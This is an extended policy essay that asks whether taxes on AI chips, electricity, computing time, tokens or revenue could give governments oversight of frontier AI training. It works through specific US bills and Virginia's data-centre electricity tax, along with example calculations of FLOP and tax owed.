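# Taxing AI compute as a way to build oversight of AI

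## Why a tax might produce oversight

A compute tax is a tax on the computing behind artificial intelligence. It might be charged on AI hardware, the time the hardware runs, the electricity it draws, the operations it performs or the text it processes. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, told the Wall Street Journal that half a year earlier one would have heard of the idea "only in very select circles", as PYMNTS reported. Virginia's legislators have approved what *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes as apparently the first US tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar of Texas led the introduction of a bill in Congress that would tax AI by the token, a small piece of text. The tax rate would follow the unemployment rate and the revenue would go to job programmes, according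 to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*.

Supporters of these taxes mostly want money, or help for workers whom AI displaces. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* says that a tax on AI slows adoption and raises revenue. A tax on compute may also help governments oversee AI, because officials have to find out how much computing AI firms do in order to collect it. People who work on AI safety have been asking for years how governments could find out much the same thing. Whether the same meters, reports and audits could serve both tax collection and oversight depends on what is taxed, who files the return and who may read it.

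### Compute as a handle on AI

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. In training, the developer feeds the model huge quantities of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question. Both training and inference consist of simple arithmetic on an enormous scale. Developers do most of it on accelerators, which are chips that perform many calculations in parallel, such as data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and engineers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and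 providers generally bill for inference by the token.

"Compute" means both this computing work and the hardware capacity that does it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full explanation of why a government that wants some control over AI might govern it through compute rather than anything else. The other technical ingredients, data and algorithms, are information, so anyone can copy them once somebody has published or stolen them. The same is true of a finished model. Accelerators are physical objects, and only one customer at a time can use a given slice of their capacity.

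AI chips are physical objects, which makes them hard to hide. A large training run needs thousands of chips with fast networking between them, in a building that may cover several football fields and that needs power and cooling to match. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip in 2023, would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Being physical also makes the chips what economists call excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can cut a user off, if necessary by unplugging the chips.

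Compute is also easy to count. An inspector can count chips, and the chips have known speeds. The FLOP of a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform in a second, times the fraction of that peak speed they achieve in practice, times the number of seconds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If 20,000 of them train one model at 40 per cent of peak, they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about 145 days. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the US government of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

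Finally, few firms sell compute. According to figures Sastry and colleagues collected, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the lithography machines TSMC depends on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated compute rental outside China.

Compute is hard to hide, has an agreed unit, and passes through a few large firms. These properties make it useful for oversight and also close to an ideal tax base. Most of the intuition that a compute tax could double as an oversight tool comes from this overlap.

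Sastry and colleagues describe several limits to overseeing AI through compute. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and a rougher one for how dangerous it is. Some narrow systems, such as those used in biology, may be risky at a small fraction of a general model's compute. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that any given ability requires. A single copy of a trained model runs on comparatively little hardware, so a search for large data centres won't find every copy. Even when a data centre is found, it may not be clear which models run inside it. Sastry and colleagues recommend not regulating small-scale computing at all.

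### What an overseer would want to know

A safety overseer would want to know who holds large amounts of compute, which big training runs are under way, how large each run is, and what the resulting models can do. The executive order asked for nearly all of this. Companies had to report the existence, location and total computing power of any very large cluster (more than 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre, with fast networking). They also had to report planned and ongoing training runs above the threshold, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. According to Sastry and colleagues, before the order the government typically learned of an advanced model when the public did.

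Compute providers, the firms that own or run data centres and either rent out the capacity or use it themselves, have billing information and basic technical data on how their hardware is running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) judges that these records would probably be enough to tell a large training run from inference and to estimate the compute each used, without reading the customer's code or data. It adds that the methods still need to become robust against customers who try to disguise their workloads. Combined with an identity check on the customer, the records could show who carried out which training runs and how large they were.

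Even an accurate count of operations does not show what a model can do, which data went into it, or whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation. A compute provider cannot currently confirm which data was used or whether the evaluation was run without direct access to the customer's code and data.

A tax return that gave one annual compute figure per firm would also not separate out the training run that an overseer cares about. Most AI compute goes to inference. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business, which once put inference at 90 per cent of its workload, and Google's figure for 2019 to 2021 was 60 per cent of its machine-learning energy use. The annual figure would therefore mostly reflect how many customers the firm served.

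### The argument as a chain

The case that a tax would yield oversight as a by-product, by a side route, has four links.

1. The tax needs a measured base. Nobody can owe a dollar per chip-hour until somebody counts chip-hours.
2. Measurement leaves records: meter readings, usage logs, invoices, and a return with a firm's name on it.
3. Officials audit the records, with legal power to demand the books and penalties for false returns.
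4. A body responsible for AI safety gets to use what the auditors hold.

Any one of these links can fail while the tax still raises money. A tax on AI firms' profits fails at the first link because it doesn't require measuring compute. The fourth link depends on law rather than engineering, because even an accurate meter doesn't help a safety body if tax secrecy prevents that body from seeing the readings.

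The reasoning is much older than AI. In his September 1909 *Address at the Auditorium in Denver, Colorado*, US president William Howard Taft (1909) defended a new 1 per cent tax on corporations' net earnings, which he expected to raise about $25 million and close a deficit. He added that the tax would "incidentally" give the federal government "most valuable information" about how corporations conducted their business and about their finances. He said the country had no adequate statistics on corporations and that even their own stockholders were generally in the dark.

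Taft's version contained all the links between a tax and oversight. It taxed net income, required companies to file a public return in general terms, and let the Commissioner of Internal Revenue investigate their books and examine witnesses. But the commissioner could investigate only once there was evidence that a return was incorrect, and the findings went into "secret archives" until the president judged that the public interest called for releasing them. Taft described these limits even though he was promoting the tax partly for the information it would provide. The audit power was still real, and EBSCO's reference article on the 1909 tax calls the intrusion into corporate records as traumatic to business as the tax itself.

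I would not lean too hard on the parallel.

Taft taxed corporate finances, which were also what he wanted to know about, so an honest return gave him that information directly. A compute tax would apply to the amount of computing, so an honest return would not directly show what a model can do, which is the overseer's hardest question.

The side-route argument often appears alongside a simpler claim, that revenue from an AI tax can pay for oversight. Faivre and Cen give this as one of their three main reasons for taxing AI. This claim does not depend on any of the four links. A windfall tax on profits could pay for a large inspectorate without creating a record of any training run. A compute tax could produce excellent records even if its rate were so low that it raised almost no money.

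### Who comes near the argument

Among writers on tax, Faivre and Cen come closest to arguing that a tax could produce oversight. They point out that firms already know how to file and pay taxes, and that governments already know how to assess, audit and enforce them. Tax authorities also hold records on many AI firms and can check new filings against them, so an AI tax could start sooner than an oversight programme designed from scratch. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax meant to fund regulators might be levied on frontier training compute, because frontier training creates the need for regulators. They close by describing taxes as helping to "reveal, price, and potentially correct" some of AI's harms.

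Most of their case concerns the pricing and the money, though, and the machinery they describe belongs mainly to the third link. An auditor can compare a developer's corporate income-tax return with a cloud provider's invoices to learn what the developer spent on computing. This is of some use, but the return doesn't list chip-hours or FLOP. Faivre and Cen acknowledge the gap when they discuss pitfalls. They write that even for electricity and water, separating AI's use from that of a data centre's other work requires metering systems and reporting standards.

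Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue in the opposite direction, from oversight to tax. They propose a token tax, a percentage added to the bill for inference, so a 10 per cent rate would add ten cents to a dollar's worth of tokens. They argue that one of its two main advantages is that it is "enforceable through existing compute governance infrastructure". Compute providers would keep their own logs of token use, and tax authorities would check AI companies' returns against them. If that failed, the authorities would fall back on official estimates, and then on inspections of the model itself.

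Calling this infrastructure "existing" overstates how developed it is. Irwin and colleagues cite Sastry and colleagues, who in 2024 described compute governance as "still in its infancy", and they call the first two stages of their own audit unsolved problems. To cover companies that run open models on their own machines, where no cloud provider can observe them, they would rely on an international registry of advanced GPUs. That registry is also a proposal from Sastry and colleagues, who left open how to attach a unique identifier to each chip cheaply without damaging it, and who wanted questions about privacy and misuse answered before anyone set the registry up.

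A smaller example of the same reversal comes from the Effective Altruism Forum, where *Data Taxation* proposes a tax on data to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence. A commenter doubted that anyone could enforce the tax effectively and suggested combining it with monitoring firmware on GPUs and server tracking.

### Each side counting on the other

Taken together, these proposals are circular. People who hope a tax will produce oversight expect the tax authority to build the compute meters, while people who hope to enforce a tax through compute governance expect the safety regulator to have built them already. If each agency waits for the other, neither will build them. If the safety regulator builds them first, the tax may raise a good deal of money, but it will not have produced the oversight.

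A compute tax could draw on some measurements that companies already make for commercial reasons, without a request from a tax authority or safety regulator. Cloud customers often pay by the chip-hour, so providers track chip-hours. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that four major vendors, including Anthropic, Amazon and Google, routinely count the tokens in every request. The provider sends the customer the input and output counts with each response, uses them for billing and keeps a record of them.

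However, a billing meter has weaknesses as evidence for the state. Customers have a reason to complain if the provider overcounts their usage, but not if it reports a lower count to the tax office. Irwin and colleagues assume an adversary that does both, overcharging its users and under-reporting to the authorities. A harder problem is that a firm that trains its own model on its own chips may not bill anyone, so the runs of most interest to an overseer may leave the fewest commercial records. Because several of the largest AI developers are also compute providers or have close ties to one, Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not escape scrutiny by classing its computing as internal.

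Counting compute is less of a gap than giving outsiders a way to trust the count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which detects how compute is being used, from verification, which proves that a firm's claims about its compute are true. It sorts twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by feasibility. A revenue agency is a plausible candidate to pay for verification, since it would lose tax revenue whenever a firm under-reported its compute.

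But a revenue agency can also collect a tax without knowing what a firm actually did. The official estimates in the scheme of Irwin and colleagues amount to a norm tax, which charges for typical use when the taxpayer's own count is unreliable. An agency that can raise enough this way, or from an electricity bill, has little reason to pay for a better meter.

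## What would be taxed: chips, electricity, computing time, tokens or revenue

The tax base, meaning the thing or activity that is measured and taxed, determines what a tax office learns about an AI lab. Many of the taxes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), such as a layoff tax or a tax on robotaxis, would not involve measuring computing. The bases that matter for oversight fall along a supply chain. Someone buys AI chips and installs them in a data centre. The data centre draws electricity, the chips run for a number of hours on training or inference, inference produces tokens, and the lab earns revenue by selling the tokens. A government can tax any of these steps. The remitter, who files the return and pays the tax, depends on the step and may be a chip importer, an electric utility, a compute provider or the AI company.

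A compute tax can fall on a stock, which is a quantity that exists on a given day, or on a flow, which is an amount per month or year. Thirty thousand accelerators in a building are a stock, and the chip-hours they run in June are a flow. A tax on the stock costs the owner the same whether the chips are busy or idle. The tax return would list the owner's chips, so an overseer could work out how large a training run the owner is able to carry out. A tax on the flow leaves a record of use, which is better evidence of whether the owner did carry one out. Executive Order 14110 asked companies for both the total computing power of a cluster, which is a stock, and the FLOP used in a training run, which is a flow.

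### Chips

A chip tax could charge a fixed sum per accelerator or a percentage of the price. Ramzanali lists two versions: a tax on computer equipment, which data-centre operators would pay, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips, which importers and exporters would pay. If the tax is charged once, at purchase, tax returns would record only new purchases. To work out what a firm currently holds, officials would have to add up several years of returns and subtract whatever the firm had scrapped or resold. Returns for an annual equipment tax would list the firm's current holdings directly.

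Virginia already has records of hardware purchases because it exempts qualifying data centres from its sales tax on computer equipment. To qualify, an operator generally has to invest at least $150 million, create at least 50 well-paid jobs and sign an agreement with the state's economic development authority (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). A 2021 law requires the Virginia Department of Taxation to publish aggregate figures every two years. Operators reported $33.2 billion of exempt purchases in the 2025 fiscal year. Donnellan (2026), in *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs*, puts the benefit to operators at about $1.94 billion and notes that nobody independently verified the estimate.

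The exempt purchases include software, chillers and backup generators, so nobody can work out from the $33.2 billion how many accelerators were bought. Any tax on the dollar value of equipment has the same weakness. To count chips, an overseer would need either a tax charged per chip or a schedule attached to the tax return that lists models and quantities.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate in June 2026, contains some of the fullest legal definitions of AI hardware. The bill would make AI companies pay a tax in newly issued shares until the government held half of each company. It defines "AI computing infrastructure" as chips, and products containing chips, that "will be used" in an AI data centre or in training or deploying models "at scale". This definition depends on the buyer's plans, which a chip seller may not know,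 and the bill sets no figure for "at scale".

The bill's definition of an AI data centre is easier to apply, because a site can meet it on physical criteria alone. A site qualifies if its peak power exceeds 20 megawatts and it can either deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid. An inspector could check these criteria without learning anything about the models the site runs.

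Sanders's bill also requires customers to report their purchases. Any business that spends more than a set amount in a year on AI hardware, data centres, AI services or advanced robotics must file a return that states the amount and names each seller. The threshold comes from elsewhere in the tax code, where it started at $25 million and rises with inflation. This is third-party reporting, in which someone other than the taxpayer reports the same transaction. From these returns the Treasury could work out who buys AI capacity from whom and for how much money, but not how many chips were sold or what they computed. The bill does not require anyone to report compute itself or to pass the returns to a safety agency.

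### Electricity

Virginia has taxed data-centre electricity since 1 July 2026. The tax became law on 29 June as part of the state budget and runs until 30 June 2028, with the first collection due in September 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets a rate of $0.011 per kilowatt-hour on "all electricity consumed at each data center per month". The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds any excess to operators in proportion to what each paid. Donnellan calculates that collections would reach the cap at about 54.5 terawatt-hours a year, an average load of roughly 6.2 gigawatts. A 100-megawatt site running at 90 per cent of its maximum would owe about $8.7 million a year before refunds.

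For grid power, the supplier adds the tax as a separate line on the data centre's bill and passes the money to the State Corporation Commission, which regulates Virginia's utilities. If a building's owner, operator and tenants all meet the law's definition of a data-centre operator, whoever is responsible for the utility account owes the tax, according to the National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). An AI lab that rents half a building may therefore never appear in the commission's records. Donnellan thinks operators of shared buildings may need to review their submetering and their audit rights. If they start charging each tenant by meter reading, a private company, rather than the state, will hold the record of each tenant's power use.

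A data centre that generates its own power must also file a monthly return with the commission and report its usage every quarter to Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality, which must verify the figure with the commission. This is a small working example of the fourth link in the argument from tax to oversight, because the tax law itself requires operators to report to a regulator outside the tax system. The third link is also in place, because the law borrows its rules on audit, penalties and appeals from the state's older tax on electricity consumption. The law requires reports of electricity use but not of compute, and it doesn't require anyone to share information with a body responsible for AI safety.

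The law doesn't mention AI. It covers any facility whose main service is to centralise the storage, management and processing of digital data and whose equipment can handle at least one megawatt of power. It excludes facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications. The kilowatt-hours reported on a tax return could therefore have been used for an AI training run, a bank's records or a video archive.

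A federal version would have the same limitation. In August 2026, Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced H.R. 10102, which would charge data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. According to Thomson Reuters, she projects that it would raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 terawatt-hours of taxable electricity.

### Computing time

A tax on computing time would charge by the chip-hour or, if officials could verify the number of operations, by the FLOP. The compute provider would be the natural party to remit it. The Cato Institute (2026), which is sceptical of the idea, notes that the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang wants a tax on computing power and that the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson thinks one is worth considering as a way to slow automation. But none of the federal proposals from Wyden, Salinas, Sanders, Casar and Kelly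 uses either unit. Ramzanali's list of 34 taxes has no separate entry for either one, and the closest it includes is a tax on cloud computing.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model laws for US state legislators to copy, has written one against taxes that single out AI. *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act* explicitly defines computing power as a system's capacity to process data or execute tasks, measured by factors that include processing speed, memory capacity, data throughput and energy consumption. These factors have different units, and they mix a system's capacity (speed and memory) with the energy it uses over time. A ban can use such a broad definition because it works better the more it covers, but a tax law would have to pick one unit to apply the rate to.

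A 2023 proposal would have taxed large training runs in order to slow them. It differs from most of the 2026 measures in its purpose and in the records it would require. A firm's annual total of chip-hours is not enough to assess a tax on training runs above some size, because most of those hours may go to inference. The firm would have to report each run and its size separately, which is very close to what a safety overseer would ask for. The tax would also need a rule for where one run ends and the next begins, which a tax on total chip-hours would not. Developers usually train a model in several stages, sometimes months apart, and a firm that counted each stage as a separate run might keep every run below the threshold.

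Sanders's bill brings training compute into tax law in a more limited way, as a threshold that helps decide which companies are covered. One of the businesses it covers is "AI services", which means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury and the Commerce Department would adjust this threshold every year as training methods became more efficient. A company whose largest model took 10²⁵ operations and one whose largest took 10²⁷ would both hand over half their shares, so the Treasury would have no reason to find out how far above the threshold either one was. Often it would not even need to check whether a company had reached the threshold, because a company that runs AI data centres is in a covered business whatever it has trained.

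### Tokens

A token tax can charge per token or take a percentage of what the tokens are worth, and the choice affects what the tax return must include. Mark Cuban, an American investor, has proposed a charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens. The company remitting such a tax would need a token count to work out what it owed, so the count would have to go on the return. For a percentage of the bill, such as the 10 per cent that Irwin and colleagues use as an illustration, the return needs to show only the amount of money. Auditors might ask for token logs to check that amount, but the return could leave them out. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, told Fortune (2026) that his company was willing to pay 10 per cent on its token usage.

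Other proposals are vaguer about the unit. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California in 2026, suggested charging "a fraction of a cent" for corporate AI use. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* points out that Steyer gave no number, though his campaign said the tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use" and not to consumers.

Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, is the main federal token tax. The U.S. House of Representatives' record of the bill (2026) describes its purpose as taxing "artificial intelligence token usage", which suggests a charge per token. The formula is different. According to PRIA's summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company would calculate two amounts each year and pay the larger one. Let *V* be the fair market value of the tokens it processes, *R* the payments it receives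 for AI services, and *C* the value of certain transactions with related companies. Then

tax = the larger of *t* × *V* and *s* × (*R* + *C*).

The rates *t* and *s* depend on U-4, an official US unemployment measure that also counts people who want a job but have given up looking. While U-4 is 5 per cent or lower, *t* is 2 per cent and *s* is 3 per cent. Both go up when U-4 rises above 5 per cent.

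Since *s* is one and a half times *t*, the token amount is larger only if *V* is more than 1.5 times (*R* + *C*). A company that sells nearly all its tokens at the market price would pay on its revenue, and a mistake in its token count would usually not change the tax. The count would matter for a company that gave many tokens away to free users or used many in its own business. Taxing these uses seems to be the reason for having two amounts, and it is also useful for oversight, because sales figures don't reveal heavy internal use of a model.

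Whether the bill would tax internal use depends on which tokens it counts. PRIA refers to tokens "processed". *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, refers to the value of the tokens that companies "sell", which would exclude internal use unless the related-company rule covered it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a separate rule because their developers may sell no tokens. According to Casar's announcement, the company deploying the model would pay if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. An auditor applying that rule would need payroll records and some evidence of why jobs were lost. A firm running the same model on the same number of chips to design new drugs might not have to pay or file anything.

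The bill would also give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to report on how AI affects work, including lower pay and shorter hours. Neither PRIA's summary nor Casar's announcement mentions a duty to report compute or to share token records with a safety agency. The Treasury would write the rules with the Commerce and Labor departments, so one of the three could still ask for token logs.

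Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona chose a different unit for his Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced on 24 September 2026. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) lists three taxes in the bill: on digital advertising revenue, on AI usage "based on generated data", and on the excess profits of AI firms. The bill puts a price on "computational processing" and defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data, a definition that a Bloomberg Tax column quoted by Leahey (2026) points out is odd.

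The computing needed to produce a kilobyte of data varies enormously. Ten kilobytes hold about 10,000 characters of English text, or some 2,500 tokens. A small model on a laptop can write that much in a few minutes, while a frontier model might reason for an hour on a rack of accelerators before producing an answer of the same length. Each answer would count as one ten-kilobyte unit, and a one-megabyte image would count as a hundred. A tax return in these units would be a poor guide even to inference compute, and the tax would favour the firms that do the most computing per kilobyte, which are often the firms of most interest to an overseer.

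According to Roll Call, a council of AI experts would oversee the fund, which would pay for job programmes and unemployment benefits. The article doesn't mention any requirement to report compute or share records with a safety agency.

### Revenue

Revenue is the easiest base to measure, because companies already keep accounts. Fortune reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that the federal government could take 3 per cent of the revenue from model usage. The AI company would pay the tax and file a return, which would need only one figure. Officials would learn little from it beyond how much customers had spent on AI. If the price per token halved while usage doubled, the reported revenue would not change.

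The revenue tax that Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed in August 2026 would produce much more detail. It would apply further up the supply chain, to data centres. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* describes an excise (a tax on a specific good or activity) at a "low single-digit rate" on the gross receipts of data-centre operators. Whoever runs the site and can sell its services would remit the tax, whether or not they own the building. The proposal would exempt small company IT departments, internet infrastructure, and small local operators that don't sell to the largest cloud companies.

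Many of the largest AI data centres have no receipts to tax, because the company that owns them uses them for its own AI service and doesn't bill itself. The white paper proposes a "deemed minimum" for these sites. For each one, officials would add together part of the cost of its buildings and equipment, its annual spending on rent, wages and electricity, and a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The company would pay tax on this figure or on the site's actual receipts, whichever was greater. This works much like the norm tax that Irwin and colleagues propose as a fallback.

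The deemed minimum depends on both the cost of a site's equipment, which reflects its capacity, and its spending on electricity, which reflects how hard it ran that year. It is calculated separately for each site. For all but the largest companies, the share of a site's assets that came into service before 2024 would be exempt. In the white paper's example, a data centre with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would get a 20 per cent reduction. To claim it, the operator would need to know what every significant asset cost and when it came into service. An overseer would find that information more useful than anything else in the federal proposals, because it comes close to the inventory that a chip tax would provide, although in dollars rather than numbers of chips.

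The deemed minimum would apply to few companies, but it would still cover the biggest AI data centres. The white paper suggests limiting it to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and to sites where a single customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services takes more than half the capacity. The white paper does not propose any duty to keep particular records, report compute or share data with a safety agency. It calls for the figures to stop companies from avoiding the tax.

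Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson object in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the proposals add significant complexity. They may well be right about tax policy. But the complexity may be useful for oversight, because much of it consists of questions about individual data centres, and a simpler tax would involve fewer of them.

Sanders's bill uses revenue only to determine who has to pay, covering companies whose AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year. These companies would pay in shares. A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and place representatives on each company's board, with instructions to promote goals that include public safety. A director can ask management what the company is training and how it tests its models. A tax paid in cash would not give the government this access, because it comes with ownership.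 Neither Sanders's bill nor Kelly's had a co-sponsor by late September 2026, according to Roll Call.

### One lab in one month

Suppose a lab owns 30,000 H100-type accelerators in a Virginia data centre. For a 30-day month, it uses 20,000 to train a new model and 10,000 to run an older one for paying customers. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the training chips perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the month, and the new model crosses Sanders's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on the fifteenth day. Customers of the older model use 10 trillion tokens and pay an average of $3 per million, for a total of $30 million.

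The site uses 27 million kilowatt-hours in the month, excluding cooling and networking. This assumes the power draw that Sastry and colleagues give for H100s, and the same draw for training and inference.

| Base | What the return contains | Tax for the month | The training run in the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | 30,000 accelerators | No proposed rate | Absent, but the count sets an upper limit of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month |
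| Electricity, at Virginia's rate | 27 million kWh | $297,000 | 18 million kWh, mixed with the rest |
| Computing time | 21.6 million chip-hours | No proposed rate | 14.4 million chip-hours, visible if the return lists jobs separately |
| Tokens, at Cuban's rate | 10 trillion tokens | Up to $5 million | Absent |
| AI revenue, at Amodei's rate | $30 million | $900,000 | Absent |

Chip tax records would show that the lab is able to train a model. If the tax is charged only at purchase, they would show this just once, in the month the lab bought the chips. An electricity tax return would show the training run as extra load. If the 20,000 training chips had been idle the month before, reported use would have risen from about 9 million kilowatt-hours to 27 million (a smaller rise in practice, since idle chips still draw some power). An official would see that something large had started at the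 site but could not tell whether it was a training run or a surge of new customers. Computing time comes closest to what an overseer wants, because anyone can estimate the run's FLOP from the 14.4 million chip-hours spent on one job, the type of chip and a guess at how efficiently it ran.

The tax returns for tokens and revenue cover only the older model. The new model also processes tokens during training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 200 billion parameters would process about 17 trillion tokens in this month, more than the customers bought. A tax on sales misses those tokens because nobody sells them.

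Under Casar's bill, the lab's tax would depend on whether the tokens "processed" include those used in training. If only sold tokens count, the lab pays $900,000 (3 per cent of $30 million), since that is more than the alternative of $600,000 (2 per cent). If training tokens also count, and officials value them at the price customers pay, the token amount rises to about $1.6 million and the lab pays that instead. It would then have to report the size of its training data, which an overseer needs, along with the number of parameters, to estimate the training FLOP.

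Measured in Kelly's units, the training run would be far smaller than the inference, despite using twice the chip-hours. If a fifth of the tokens customers paid for were output, at about four bytes each, inference would come to 800 million units of 10 kilobytes. The training run produces only the finished model, a file of about 400 gigabytes. Even if the bill counted that file as generated data, it would come to 40 million units, a twentieth of the inference figure.

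Wyden's tax would treat a training run differently depending on who owns the hardware. A lab that owned 30,000 accelerators would have far less than $25 billion of data-centre assets, so it would fall outside the deemed minimum, and its training would create no receipts. If it rented the same chips from a compute provider at $2 per chip-hour, the provider would have receipts of $43.2 million, including $28.8 million for the training run. The provider's tax return would show the receipts but not what the customer had done with the chips.

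Suppose that in the following month the lab withdraws the old model and moves all 30,000 chips to training. Its token count and revenue would fall to zero, so an official who saw only those returns would think the lab had shut down, even though it was doing more training than before. The chip count, kilowatt-hours and total chip-hours would not change. Only a return that listed computing time job by job would show that the training run had grown by half.

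## How AI compute can be measured for tax

A tax return that listed computing time for each job would still need a figure for the size of each training run. No single instrument measures this, so engineers estimate it from the model or the hardware, and an auditor has to decide how far to trust the numbers used in the estimate.

### Two estimates of one training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is therefore about

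6 × parameters × training tokens = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The hardware estimate is

chips × peak speed × utilisation × time,

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. On the same cluster as in the earlier example, 20,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second each at 40 per cent utilisation, this run takes 6 million seconds, or about 69 days.

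The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use either method. Developers need to estimate their training compute because the EU's AI Act gives them extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula that multiplies parameters by training tokens by six suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, so an auditor who multiplied by the full parameter count would overestimate the training compute.

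Only the developer knows the number of training tokens for certain, but invoices and the data centre itself provide evidence of the number of chips and days. Utilisation is the least certain part of the hardware estimate. If an auditor knows only that it was between 30 and 50 per cent, the estimate ranges from 3.6 × 10²⁵ to 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At a hypothetical tax rate of $1 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer would owe between $3.6 million and $6 million. A tax on chip-hours would avoid this problem, because the run used 33 million chip-hours whatever the utilisation was.

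An auditor could also compare the two estimates. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, lists this among the ways to verify a declared figure. Suppose the developer admits to only 10 trillion tokens, which halves its declared compute to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At full speed its chips could have performed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 69 days, so the declaration implies a utilisation of 20 per cent. That is low but plausible. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Nvidia staff reviewed a group of large internal clusters, training averaged about 20 per cent over two weeks. The comparison could therefore easily miss a developer who hid half of a run, though it would expose one who hid nine-tenths.

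Utilisation can also be much higher than an auditor would guess. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the European Commission's hardware formula to each stage of training. Utilisation was 85 per cent in a stage that used long texts, and about 35 per cent, with wide variation, in a stage of reinforcement learning on short tasks. The larger model's total came to 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2.2 times what a tax office would have calculated by assuming a flat 30 per cent. The developers measured utilisation on a smaller model and assumed that the larger one behaved the same way. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its worked examples where it has only chip-hours.

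The total also depends on what the law counts as training. The Commission's general rule covers all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. Developers must include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples they discard. They may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, the training of a parent model whose outputs the new one learns from, and the recalculation of intermediate results to save memory. A cluster's chip-hours will therefore exceed those counted in the declared figure even when the developer is honest. An auditor needs records of individual jobs to tell whether the gap comes from these lawful exclusions or from a hidden training run.

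The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer judges it accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. In the example, a report of 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would pass. This tolerance does little harm when regulators only need to know whether a model is above 10²⁵ FLOP, but under a tax per FLOP, that report would cut the developer's bill by 23 per cent.

### The electricity meter

Five kinds of record could support or contradict the developer's figure. The table follows the example from the socket to the return.

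| Record | Who holds it | Entry for the example run | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | Electricity supplier | 42 million kWh | Power generated on site; other equipment behind the same meter |
| Chip telemetry | Whoever runs the servers | Power, clock speed and activity, second by second | Software that invents or replays readings |
| Cloud bill | Compute provider | 33 million chip-hours | A false report by the provider; a run split between accounts |
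| FLOP estimate | Developer | 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Wrong utilisation or token total; work left out |
| Token count | Company that sells the model | None until sales begin | Hidden tokens; a different way of splitting text |

The 42 million kilowatt-hour figure assumes the power draw that Sastry and colleagues give for H100 chips and leaves out cooling and networking. The electricity supplier's meter reading is probably the hardest of these records for a data-centre operator to alter, but it is also one of the hardest to convert into a number of computing operations.

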